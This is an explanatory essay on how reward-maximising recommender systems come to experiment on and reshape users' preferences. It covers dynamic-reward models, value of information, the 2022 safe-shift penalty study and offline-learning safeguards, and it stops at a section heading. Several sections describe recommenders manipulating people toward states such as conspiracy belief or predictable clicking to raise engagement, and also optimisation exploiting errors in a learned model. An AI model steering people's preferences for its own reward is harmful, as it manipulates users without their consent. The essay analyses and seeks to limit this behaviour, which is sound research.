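# Limiting how AI systems experiment on people to learn how their preferences change

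## Why uncertainty about how people change can lead a system to experiment on them

Recommender systems, chat assistants and other AI systems that interact repeatedly with the same person usually keep a *user model*, an estimate of what that person prefers. Most methods for building one assume that preferences stay fixed, but they often change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations help turn into an obsessed fan over a weekend. A person's *preference dynamics* are the rule by which their preferences change over time, including in response to what a system shows or says.

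A system can plan around changes in people's preferences if it predicts them well, but how preferences change is hard to infer from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition among the ways it happens. When a listener's taste shifts, a recommender cannot determine from the shift alone which of these caused it, or whether its own recommendations contributed. The obvious way to find out is to try something and observe the result. In an experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users, and the emotions those users expressed shifted. Asking people directly is gentler but not neutral, since the wording of a question can itself shape the preference they report.

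People designed the Facebook experiment, but a system that maximises reward can start experimenting on people without anyone having planned it, because the experiments increase its reward. A *probe* is an action taken on a person that is worth taking only because of what it reveals.

### Preferences as part of the state

The standard model of sequential choice in AI is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the last assumption. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, adds a parameter θ for the person's cognitive state, which takes in preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person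 evaluates events. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action a, taken in world state s with a person in state θ, leads to world state s′ and a person in state θ′. One action changes the world and the person together.

In their simplest example, a system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, roughly as a recommender trained on clicks does, will expose him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Whether this is good for Bob depends on which of his two reward functions we use to judge it, and no *policy* (a rule for choosing actions)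 is best under both.

Judging whether a system influenced Bob requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different probability distribution over sequences of θ than inaction would. They concede that inaction can be hard to define in practice.

They also assume that the system already knows the dynamics, though they grant that in practice "they would have to be learned". This assumption doesn't weaken their argument, because if the question of which Bob to serve has no clear answer even with full knowledge, it won't have one with less. But learning the dynamics is difficult. Kanwal and Tran point out that a person's preference state is hidden, so a system has to infer it from behaviour, feedback and language. The effect of an action on that state is even harder to infer if nobody has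 ever taken the action.

### What a trial is worth

A Bayesian system starts with probabilities for rival hypotheses and revises them as data arrive into what is called a *posterior*. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an online shop that suggests a series of products to a customer. Each suggestion can change the customer's state, including their willingness to keep shopping, and the shop learns the probabilities of these changes while it sells. In the simplest version, the posterior is a table of counts. If three out of ten customers have responded to an advertisement by staying longer, the estimate is 3/10, and if the next customer does the same, it becomes 4/11.

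The step that matters for experimentation is to treat the posterior as part of the state. In a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process the system plans over pairs (s, φ), where φ is the posterior, and the best attainable value satisfies

V(s, φ) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, φ, a) V(s′, φ′) ].

Here the sum runs over possible next states s′, γ discounts later reward, and φ′ is the system's posterior after seeing s′. An action can therefore score well because it leads to a φ′ that allows better decisions, even if nobody programmed the system to be curious. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty whose removal raises future returns. The number of pairs of state and posterior to consider grows exponentially with the depth of planning, so working systems can only approximate the calculation. How strongly a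 particular system tends to experiment will depend on the approximation it uses.

The *value of information* is the expected gain from being able to act on what an observation shows. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as "the expected gain in future decision quality".

Suppose a recommender has ten rounds left with a person. The usual item yields a reward of 0.5 per round. An immersive item, perhaps a serial made to absorb its audience, yields 0.3 in its first round. After that, it yields 0.9 per round if the person is malleable and 0.3 if not. The system estimates a probability of 0.3 that the person is malleable, and the first round of the immersive item will reveal whether they are.

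| Policy | Total if malleable | Total if not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the immersive item | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |
| Show it in all ten rounds | 8.4 | 3.0 | 4.62 |
| Show it once, then choose | 8.4 | 4.8 | 5.88 |

The trial gives up 0.2 in the first round, the difference between the two items. With probability 0.3 it leads to an extra 0.4 in each of the nine rounds that follow, which is worth 1.08 on average. The net gain is 0.88, all of which comes from the system being able to act on what it learns in the first round. If it had to pick one item and stay with it, it would choose the usual item, which is worth 5.0 compared with 4.62 for the other, and the person would never see the other item.

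The trial can be worthwhile even when malleability is unlikely. With ten rounds left, it is worthwhile if the probability of malleability is above 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. At the original probability of 0.3, it is worthwhile with three rounds left but loses money on average with two.

Two features of the example also apply to real people. First, the system learns that someone is malleable in the same round that it changes them, so it cannot find this out before deciding whether to influence them. Second, the 0.9 payoff is recorded after the change. Like Bob's later ratings, it doesn't show whether the person would have agreed to the change beforehand.

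### Active and passive learning

*Active learning* means choosing actions partly for what their results will reveal. *Passive learning* means updating on whatever results come in. The distinction is older than recommender systems. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) separates controllers that use only past measurements from those that also account for future ones. The second type can estimate how much an observation will help before making it, and so can weigh the benefit of an experiment against its drawbacks. The first type may still learn a good deal as a by-product of actions chosen for other reasons, which the paper calls "accidental" learning.

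A passive planner uses the current posterior φ in place of φ′ in the equation above. It updates when data arrive, but it ignores future updates when it chooses. For the ten rounds, it compares 5.0 with 4.62 and shows the usual item every time. It therefore never receives informative data, and its estimate of malleability stays at 0.3.

Uncertainty can also discourage experiments, even when a planner anticipates learning. A strong action whose effect is poorly known may go badly, which gives the planner a reason to hold back that Bar-Shalom and Tse call caution. In six of the seven cases they simulated, caution outweighed probing. However, those were two-period problems, which left only one period to use anything learned, and the ten-round example also favours caution when only two rounds remain. A recommender or assistant that expects to deal with someone for months has far more time for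 what it learns from a trial to make up for any initial loss.

### Finding out how to change someone, and doing it

A system may act on a person to find out how that person can be changed, or it may use information it already has to change them. The ten-round example contains both. The system experiments when it shows the immersive item in the first round, then uses a known effect when it shows that item to a malleable person for the next nine. A system that had this information about the person from the start would have shown the immersive item immediately and collected 8.4 without experimenting.

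*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to define the two motives separately. A variable has value of information if the system could obtain more reward by observing it before deciding. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if the system's decision can affect its reward by way of that variable. The paper applies these definitions to a recommender that selects posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to influence opinions. It might, for instance, stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The opinions the user held beforehand have value of information, because knowing them would help the recommender choose posts, but there is no instrumental control incentive on them, because the posts cannot change them.

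Everitt and colleagues propose removing the control incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts, so that changing the user's opinions earns no reward. This does not by itself limit experiments, because someone must still gather the data for that model. They suggest training it on how many clicks each post would receive if offered individually. Their framework also could not detect a probe directly, because it analyses one decision at a time and defines value of information only for variables that the decision does not affect. A probe needs a later decision that can use its result.

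A system that plans only one round ahead can also influence people without having any reason to probe them, because its plan includes no later round in which to use the information. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that chooses clickbait for the immediate reward, although it leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations.

Learning from past records or volunteers, limiting exploration, and freezing the user model can all keep a system from experimenting on a person to learn more about how their preferences change. These techniques do much less to limit how the system uses what it already knows. It can still use its existing estimates to influence a person's preferences without learning anything in the process.

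### How to count the costs

Most algorithms that limit exploration come with guarantees about *regret*, the reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define it, for repeated choices among actions whose payoffs follow fixed probabilities, as the total reward of the best action over all rounds minus the total reward of the actions taken. When a person's tastes can change, those probabilities are not fixed, so regret in the ten-round example has to be measured against the best course of action over all ten rounds. A recommender told in advance who was malleable would average 6.02. Trying the item once and then choosing has an expected regret of 0.14. Never trying it has an expected regret of 1.02, all of it from malleable people whose tastes the system left unchanged. Low regret is therefore not evidence that a system has left preferences alone,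 and may be a sign that it has changed them.

Other guarantees refer to a *baseline policy*, a known and accepted way of acting that a new system is compared with or falls back to. Always showing the usual item would be a natural baseline here. The trial's reward falls 0.2 behind this baseline in the first round, but with a malleable person it is ahead by the end of the second. Carroll and colleagues measure influence by what happens to θ compared with inaction, and by that measure the trial changes three people in ten. A limit on lost reward would cover the brief deficit but not this change.

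Restraint also slows learning, because a system that isn't allowed to probe has to wait for informative events to occur in ordinary use, and some never will. It makes the user model less accurate too. After a thousand people, the passive recommender above still assigns everyone a 0.3 chance of being malleable, which is right on average, but it can't tell which people are malleable. This can hurt the people the restraint is meant to protect. One objective that Carroll and colleagues consider permits only policies under which a person's reward function evolves as it would have if the system had not acted. A system must know how its actions change people to apply such a rule exactly, and one that has never found out may change them by accident.

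## Learning from past records: the 2022 simulated recommender study

Recommenders keep records of what they showed people and what those people chose. If these records contain enough information about how preferences change, a system could learn from them without trying anything new on anyone. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on simulated people in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a user model on recorded interactions and used it to predict how people's preferences would change under recommenders that had never run. They then trained new recommenders by having them interact with the user model, and penalized some of them for shifting preferences.

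### Inferring preferences from choices

At each step the recommender shows a *slate*, or list of items, and the person picks one. A vector u_t represents the person's preferences at step t, and a vector x represents an item. Their product u_tᵀx is high when the item suits the preferences, and the study treats it as the person's engagement with the item. Preferences are part of a larger internal state z_t, which also includes anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the person expects the feed to show next. After slate s_t, the person moves to a new state with probability P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t). The state z_t plays the same role as θ in the dynamic-reward model, but here the recommender observes only slates and choices, which makes this a hidden Markov model.

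To work back from choices to preferences, a system needs a *choice model*, a rule for how people with given preferences pick from a slate. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows this rule, and they use a standard one from economics, the conditional logit:

P(x | s_t, u_t) ∝ P(s_t = x) · exp(β u_tᵀx).

The first factor is the item's share of the slate. β sets how consistently people pick what suits them. At β = 0 they pick items in proportion to their share of the slate, and at a high β they nearly always pick the best match.

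Assuming a choice model is a strong assumption, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it is almost unavoidable. Some algorithms learn the hidden dynamics and the choice rule together, but they say the best-known one requires linear dynamics and a hidden state of known size. Neither condition is likely to hold for real people. Earlier studies of preference shifts assumed far more, that the designer knows the dynamics completely.

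### Simulating people under a recommender that has never run

The user model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a person's past slates and choices and puts out a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice model then converts this distribution, together with the next slate, into a prediction of what the person will pick:

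P(x_{t+1} | history, s_{t+1}) = Σ P(x_{t+1} | u, s_{t+1}) P(u | history),

where the sum runs over possible preferences u. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become more probable. The data contain no preferences at all. The network learns about them only because every prediction has to pass through an estimate of u.

To predict the effect of a new policy π′, the designer runs the model forward:

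1. The network reads a person's recorded history and estimates their next preferences.
2. The policy π′ selects a slate on the basis of the same history.
3. The choice model gives the probability of each pick, and the program draws one at random.
4. The program adds the slate and the imagined pick to the history, as if they had happened, and returns to the first step.
5. After many such runs, it averages the estimated preferences at each future step.

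The people in the records had already used an earlier recommender, which may have changed their preferences, so running the model forward cannot show how those preferences would have developed without that recommender. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a person's initial preferences from their later choices. A further network starts from that estimate and simulates the same person under a different policy from the beginning.

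### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues list some preference changes that they are fairly willing to trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and penalise departures from them instead of defining which changes are harmful. One safe shift is for the person to keep their initial preferences, u_0. The other is the *natural preference shift*, which is how the person's preferences would have changed if a recommender had shown them random slates. A random feed approximates having no recommender.

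The penalty takes the items that the person picked under policy π and scores them twice, once by the preferences the person now has and once by the preferences they would have had under the safe shift:

D = Σ E[ x_tᵀu_t − x_tᵀu_t^safe ].

Bob's rating of conspiracy theories went from −100 to +100. If D is measured against his initial preferences, each further exposure to a conspiracy theory would add 200 to it.

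D measures the distance between valuations of particular items, so it can miss a change in the preferences themselves. In the experiment, preferences and items are directions on a circle. Suppose a recommender moves someone's preferences from 130° to 150° while showing them items at 140°. The items suit the person equally well before and after the change, so D is zero even though their preferences have changed.

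The full objective is engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences, minus ν₂ times the distance from natural ones. Both distances contain the engagement term, so the expression simplifies, after rescaling, to the sum over time of

E[ x_tᵀu_t + ν₁′ x_tᵀu_0 + ν₂′ x_tᵀu_t^random ].

The experiments weight the three terms equally (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3). A recommender then scores well if its items suit the person's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under a random feed.

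Neither safe shift is a neutral standard. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures interaction is neutral, and a random feed also structures what people encounter. Using someone's initial preferences as the standard would penalise a recommendation that led them to love jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will discourage some harmless changes. They combine the terms partly because a system that maximised only the fit with initial preferences might act to keep people from changing.

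### The simulated people and the records

Estimates of preferences can be checked directly only with simulated people, because a real person's true preferences can't be observed. The simulated people in the study start with preferences near 130° on the circle. Their preferences change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. Each person expects future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and tends to adopt preferences that would make those future slates more enjoyable.

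The designers also gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate people's preferences. The consistency parameter β varies around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. People near 270° choose more predictably, so it is easier to get high engagement from them. A recommender that plans ahead can therefore increase engagement by moving people to 270°, whereas under a random feed they drift towards 80°. The results show what such a system does when manipulation increases engagement, but not how often that is the case on real platforms.

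The records consist of 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each. Carroll and colleagues trained the user model on 7,500 of them and kept 2,500 for testing. Two policies produced the records:

- In half of the histories, the recommender picked each slate at random from a set of narrow slates, each concentrated on one kind of content.
- In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80 per cent of the time and a random narrow slate the remaining 20 per cent.

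Narrow slates chosen at random therefore make up about 60 per cent of the records, which come from a large randomised experiment on simulated people. To get equally informative records of real people, a platform would first have to run a similar experiment on them. Ordinary logs come mostly from recommenders that chose slates to please users, and they have much poorer *coverage*, meaning that they include fewer of the situations a new policy would create. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs from many different recommenders would be varied enough. Whether they would be depends on a mathematical condition that later work on linear models of changing tastes makes precise.

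The new recommenders could choose among only six slates, all of a kind that the records contain. But the records could not cover every order in which a new recommender might show them, because six slates allow more than 60 million sequences of ten and the model learned from 7,500 histories.

### What the recommenders did

The user model predicted preferences and choices in the held-back histories almost as well as exact inference that used the true dynamics. It also reproduced how the preferences of 1,000 people drifted under a random feed. This second test was fairly easy, because one of the policies used to generate the records showed the same even mix most of the time.

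Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders directly on the simulated people, which corresponds to experimenting on live users. Without a penalty, a recommender that planned over many steps drove people far from their initial preferences and gathered them in one region of the circle. It earned 7.49 in engagement, while a *myopic* recommender, which considered only the next step, earned 5.71. On the sum of the three terms, it scored 6.33 and the myopic recommender scored 9.69. The myopic recommender pushed people in the same direction but less strongly, even though it had no plan that depended on changing them.

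The table gives average totals for the recommenders that planned ahead. In each cell, the first number is the true value and the number in brackets is the learned user model's estimate.

| Objective and training | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated people | 7.49 (5.58) | −0.08 (1.28) | −1.09 (2.05) | 6.33 (8.91) |
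| No penalty, trained in the learned model | 6.40 (6.49) | −1.24 (−0.80) | −1.83 (1.48) | 3.36 (7.17) |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated people | 5.28 (5.42) | 6.21 (5.57) | 4.57 (3.88) | 16.05 (14.87) |
| Penalty, trained in the learned model | 5.48 (5.78) | 5.61 (4.94) | 4.43 (4.41) | 15.52 (15.15) |

The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so they were bound to score well on it. Comparing them with each other is more informative. Training in the learned model instead of through live experiments lowered the sum from 16.05 to 15.52, or about 3 per cent. The loss came from the terms meant to protect people, mostly the fit with their initial preferences, which was about 10 per cent lower. Engagement was slightly higher. Without the penalty, training in the learned model lowered engagement by 15 per cent.

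The loss could be larger on a real platform. The simulated recommenders had unusually varied records to learn from, and they also received estimates from the hidden Markov model. Carroll and colleagues added these estimates to speed up training, but a platform that didn't know the true dynamics could not compute them.

Learning from past records avoids experiments during training, but the finished recommender may still probe. The study's recommenders read each person's history as it grows and plan many steps ahead, so they can gain from showing slates that reveal something about the person. In the ten-round example, other people's records could have supplied the 0.3 probability of malleability and all the payoffs. Trying the immersive item on each new person would still be worth 0.88, because the records cannot show which new people are malleable. The simulated people all change by the same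 rule, so the study's recommenders had little reason to probe for malleability, and the study does not test how the penalty would affect such probing. The penalty applies to unwanted shifts that a probe causes, but not to probing itself.

### Why optimisation finds a model's errors

The unpenalised recommender trained in the learned model received an estimated score of 7.17, more than twice its true score of 3.36. Most of the gap comes from an ordinary error in the model's estimate of how people would have developed under a random feed, rather than from the recommender exploiting faults in the model. The fit with natural preferences accounts for 3.3 of the roughly 3.8-point gap, and this recommender was not trained to increase that fit. The model makes nearly the same error, 3.1, about the unpenalised recommender trained on the simulated people, which had no contact with the model and so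 could not have exploited it. How people would develop under a random feed is hard to estimate, and in separate tests the network responsible for estimating it generally did worse than the others.

Optimisation does tend to pick out errors, though, even without any intent to exploit them. Suppose a designer compares a thousand recommenders that are all truly worth 5, using a model whose estimates are equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The estimates are right on average, but the designer will choose a recommender that the model rates at 6. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection over an enormous number of possible policies. Errors can also build up, because the model predicts each choice from a history that includes the choices it has already simulated. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that agents in simulated recommendation may overfit to a simulator's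 quirks, and that small mistakes about user responses can compound into wrong conclusions about long-term welfare.

The model's engagement estimates rank the two unpenalised recommenders in the wrong order. The one trained inside the model has an estimated score of 6.49, against 5.58 for the one trained on the simulated people, but their true scores are 6.40 and 7.49. The estimate was about right for the policy that training inside the model selected, and much too low for a better policy that it passed over. On the sum of the three terms, the estimates also reverse the order of the two penalised recommenders. The one trained inside the model has an estimated score of 15.15, against 14.87 for the other, when the true scores are 15.52 and 16.05. Carroll and colleagues write that their estimates preserve the relative ordering of policies. For the sum, the estimates do rank penalised against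 unpenalised recommenders correctly, which is the comparison that matters most for safety, but they don't rank all four correctly.

These errors are especially serious for manipulative policies. Such a policy succeeds by moving people into states they would rarely reach otherwise, so the records are likely to contain few examples of people in those states, and the model has to extrapolate where errors matter most. In the study, the model estimated the penalised recommender's fit with natural preferences at 4.41, close to the true value of 4.43. For the unpenalised recommender, it estimated 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. A designer checking that recommender before release would have concluded that users would have liked its items if their preferences had developed naturally, when in fact they would have disliked them.

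A platform would not discover this mistake through ordinary use either. It can compare predicted clicks with actual clicks, but it never observes how the same user would have changed under a different feed.

### Pessimism about what the records do not cover

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of records, with no new interaction. Researchers have long known that a policy trained on a learned model can perform much worse in reality, as *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) recounts. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly.

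*MOPO* (2020) is a standard example. The algorithm learns a model of the dynamics together with an estimate u(s, a) of how wrong the model may be about action a in state s. (This u is unrelated to the preference vector.) It then trains a policy on the reduced reward

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper proves that the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that keeps to situations where u is small. If the best policy lies within well-covered territory, MOPO can come close to it. If it lies outside, the guarantee says little about how much the policy will lose.

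The guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) states this requirement as an assumption of the method. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a common way to estimate u, which is to train several models on the same records and measure how much their predictions disagree. Nothing ensures that this disagreement is as large as the true error. If several user models share a mistaken choice model, they could agree with one another and all be wrong about a person's preferences, and the penalty would then be close to zero.

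Pessimism discourages some experiments. If the records contained no immersive items, a penalty of more than 0.88 on showing one for the first time would outweigh the expected gain from the trial in the ten-round example. But if earlier recommenders had shown the item to thousands of people, the models would all estimate that three in ten are malleable, and there would be almost no penalty for trying it on the next person. Similarly, a pessimistic system can repeat a harmful manipulation strategy with little penalty if past recommenders used it often, while a gentler approach that nobody has tried incurs the penalty. Pessimism guards against inaccurate forecasts, so protecting people's preferences also requires something like the safe-shift penalty.

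A designer could subtract the model's uncertainty from its estimates of how well a policy fits people's initial and natural preferences. Doubt about whether the policy changes people would then count against it. Carroll and colleagues do not include this penalty.

A learned model is useful because it generalises beyond the records, and penalising everything outside them gives up part of that benefit. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) argues that uncertainty about dynamics and loss of reward are different kinds of quantity, so subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward can strike an unintended balance between using the model and avoiding risk. It proposes keeping a probability distribution over possible dynamics and training the policy mostly on the unfavourable ones.

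In recommendation, too much caution can also make the feed monotonous. Shu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Balancing Revisited*, subtract uncertainty from predicted reward but add a bonus for varied recommendations. On a short-video viewing dataset, removing the part of the method that promotes variety reduced total reward from 14.1 to 11.3. They measured reward and session length, so the result does not show whether the more varied feed changed people less.

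### When the choice model is wrong

All of the user model's inferences about preferences depend on the choice model. Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the system incorrect values of β around the circle. The estimates of preferences remained close to those of exact inference, though they got worse as the errors in β grew. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately, which is a useful warning sign because a platform can measure prediction accuracy without knowing anyone's preferences. The platform could also use that accuracy to compare choice models.

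The test was gentle because the altered model, though wrong about how consistently people choose, was still a logit model in which people tended to pick what suited them. Real people also click on things because they are at the top of the page, out of habit, or because a headline irritates them. A system that reads such clicks as signs of preference could hold people to preferences they never had. The test also covered only the estimates. Carroll and colleagues did not train a penalised recommender with the wrong choice model, so the effect on users is unknown.

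A model can predict choices accurately and still be wrong about preferences, because different distributions over preferences can imply exactly the same choices. If someone picks one kind of item more and more often, their preferences may have moved towards it, or they may have become more consistent in following preferences they already had. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and report that it caused no trouble in their experiments, where the form they imposed on the estimates was enough to recover good ones. With real people, nobody could check whether the estimates were good.

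### Records of real people

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied the safe-shift penalty to records of real people. The closest work uses similar methods for other purposes.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), a study at Netflix, fitted a model to the viewing of about two million American users over 35 days. A neural network estimates each person's current tastes from their viewing history, and a logit choice model, with a bonus for recommended titles, predicts what they will watch. The researchers then replaced the recommender inside the model and estimated that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 per cent, and recommending whatever is popular by 12 per cent. A random feed is also the baseline for natural preference shifts, but the study compares engagement and the variety of viewing, and does not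 report how tastes would change.

The Netflix study also shows that learning from records can depend on experiments. The model can separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's own taste because Netflix's recommender already makes some recommendations at random. To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week randomised experiment on eight groups of about a million users each, making some titles more prominent and others less. The model's predictions of where viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. This is far stronger evidence than any simulation can give, but it covers choices over only a few weeks and required an experiment on millions of people.

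Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, come closer to the training half of the 2022 method. Using the logs of 2.5 million users of a short-video platform, they trained a language model to predict how a person with a given history will respond to a given item. They froze this simulator and used its predictions as the reward for training a smaller recommender, so the recommender could try items without showing them to anyone. The reward in their experiments is a predicted star rating, with no term for changes in preferences, and the training compares items for one fixed history at a time, so it does not reward the recommender for steering people over many steps.

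The simulator's predictions correlated at 0.70 with real ratings in Amazon film reviews. Li and colleagues ran no test on live users, and in their one longer trial, of ten turns, they scored the recommender with the same simulator they had used to train it. A recommender that had learned to exploit the simulator's errors would do well in such a trial. Li and colleagues acknowledge that others could use simulated rewards to optimise for addictive behaviour.

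Other recent simulators also serve mainly to improve recommendations. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reports that a recommender tuned on simulated users achieved better business results in actual use. *MEMOIR* (2026) uses Amazon reviews to measure how people's tastes drift and rank products for them, but does not examine whether recommendations caused the drift. According to *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), most simulators generate plausible next actions but do not explicitly model how inner states, such as fatigue or curiosity, change over long periods.

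Part of the reason is that existing records cannot show how people would have reacted to alternatives they never saw. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) therefore combines real film ratings with simulated responses. Even a lasting change in what someone watches may not reflect a change in their preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary campaign for one kind of content can change people's viewing permanently without changing their tastes. When people respond to the campaign, the recommender corrects an estimate of their interest that had been too low, and it keeps showing them more of that content afterwards. A model trained on choices alone could mistake this for a preference shift, which is why the 2022 method needs a record of every slate as well as every choice.

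## How much variety the records need: identifying a linear model of changing tastes

Even billions of records can vary too little to show how a platform's recommendations change people. A simple model of changing tastes shows why successful recommenders tend to produce such records.

### Tastes that follow what people already like

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent tastes and items by vectors, as Carroll and colleagues do. Here the vectors are p_t and q, all of length one, and their product, the person's affinity for the item, is positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it. After they consume item q_t, their taste becomes

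p_t + η (p_tᵀq_t) q_t,

scaled back to length one, where η sets how far a single item can move them. People therefore drift towards items they like and away from items they dislike, a pattern that goes by the name of biased assimilation.

If a recommender keeps repeating one item, the tangent of the angle between the person's taste and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each round. Suppose η = 0.1 and the person barely likes the item at first, with a taste 80° away from it and an affinity of 0.17. The angle falls to 40° after 20 rounds and to less than 3° after 50, when affinity is nearly 1. If the angle had started at 100°, the same repetition would have driven the person's taste towards the exact opposite of the item.

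In this model, a recommender can achieve high affinity with almost no information about the person by finding an item they like slightly and recommending it repeatedly. Its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that such dynamics reward changing people's preferences instead of learning them. The records from such a recommender contain one repeated item with rising ratings. Those ratings depend only on η and the starting angle, so they reveal nothing else about the person's taste and nothing about how another item would have affected it.

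Dean and Morgenstern also design a recommender with the opposite goal, keeping taste where it started. Always showing the item closest to the person's initial taste fails, because their taste moves to that item and stays there. A random mix of items works better if its proportions make the items' pulls on taste balance. This requires a rich enough catalogue and people who become less impressionable over time. The recommender also has to infer the initial taste from ratings. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown span every dimension of taste, no other initial taste close to the true one would produce the same ratings. The proof assumes noiseless ratings and a known rule for how taste changes. They leave estimating an unknown rule to future work.

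### Learning the rule from ratings

Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, take up that problem for a different, linear rule. In the same letters as before, their model is

p_{t+1} = A p_t + B q_t + w_t
y_t = q_tᵀ C p_t + z_t.

The matrix A determines how much of a taste persists, B determines what an item does to it, and C determines how taste translates into the rating y_t. The terms w_t and z_t are random noise. The item appears in both equations because it changes the person's taste and determines which part of that taste the rating reveals. A rating of a cookery video reveals little about someone's interest in politics. The rating is *bilinear*, meaning it depends on the product of taste and item.

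Nobody observes p_t, but substituting the first equation into itself removes most of it:

y_t = Σ q_tᵀ (C Aⁱ B) q_{t−i−1} + remainder and noise, for i from 0 to L − 1.

Each matrix C Aⁱ B gives the effect of an item shown i + 1 rounds ago on the rating of the current one. L is the *memory length*, the number of past rounds the model uses. If each item has d attributes, the matrices contain d²L unknown numbers, or 4,000 for 20 attributes and a memory of ten rounds. Ordinary least-squares regression can estimate them by treating each pairing of a current attribute with a past one as a variable.

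A standard algorithm then recovers A, B and C, but only up to a change of coordinates for the hidden taste. The distance between two hidden tastes therefore depends on which coordinates the designer picks, which affects any rule that limits how far a person's taste may move. Predicted ratings are the same in any coordinates, so a penalty that compares how people value particular items, like the safe-shift penalty, remains well defined.

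### Persistent excitation

Let φ_t be the list of all d²L pairings in round t. The regression works only if these lists vary enough. The usual measure is λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ φ_t φ_tᵀ. It measures how much the lists vary in the direction where they vary least. The inputs are *persistently exciting* if λ_min keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

If λ_min is zero, some combination of effects could take any value without changing how well the model fits. For example, if a recommender shows football and boxing clips only in pairs, always in the same order, we can estimate from the records how a pair affects later ratings, but not how much each clip contributes.

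The main result of Sattar and colleagues is that, with high probability, the estimation error is at most about

K / √λ_min,

where K grows with the noise and the number of unknowns. K also includes an allowance for influences older than L rounds, which only a longer memory can reduce. The bound requires λ_min above zero, items of limited size, and independent noise that averages zero. It does not require random items. Randomness enters in a second theorem, which shows that items drawn independently, with equal variation in every direction, make λ_min at least (T − L)/4 once the number of rounds T is large enough. The error then falls in proportion to 1/√T.

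Random items are one way to guarantee variety, but a platform could check whether its existing records are varied enough without them. λ_min depends only on what the platform showed, so the platform can compute it without knowing how people responded.

The proof of the first bound does not cover a recommender that responds to people, although Sattar and colleagues describe the bound as valid whatever policy collected the data. The proof treats the items as given and assumes that the noise averages zero whichever items were shown. Suppose someone takes up running for reasons of their own and rates a running video highly. The recommender then shows more running videos, and the regression attributes part of the interest to those videos, although the interest came first. Choosing items at random avoids this error because the items do not depend on anything the person did.

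The model is also *stable*, meaning the effect of each item fades geometrically. A recommendation that permanently changed someone's tastes would violate this assumption, so the bounds do not cover permanent changes, which people may have most reason to worry about. According to a tutorial by Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, nobody has yet extended the methods that handle lasting effects to bilinear ratings.

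### The cost of random rounds

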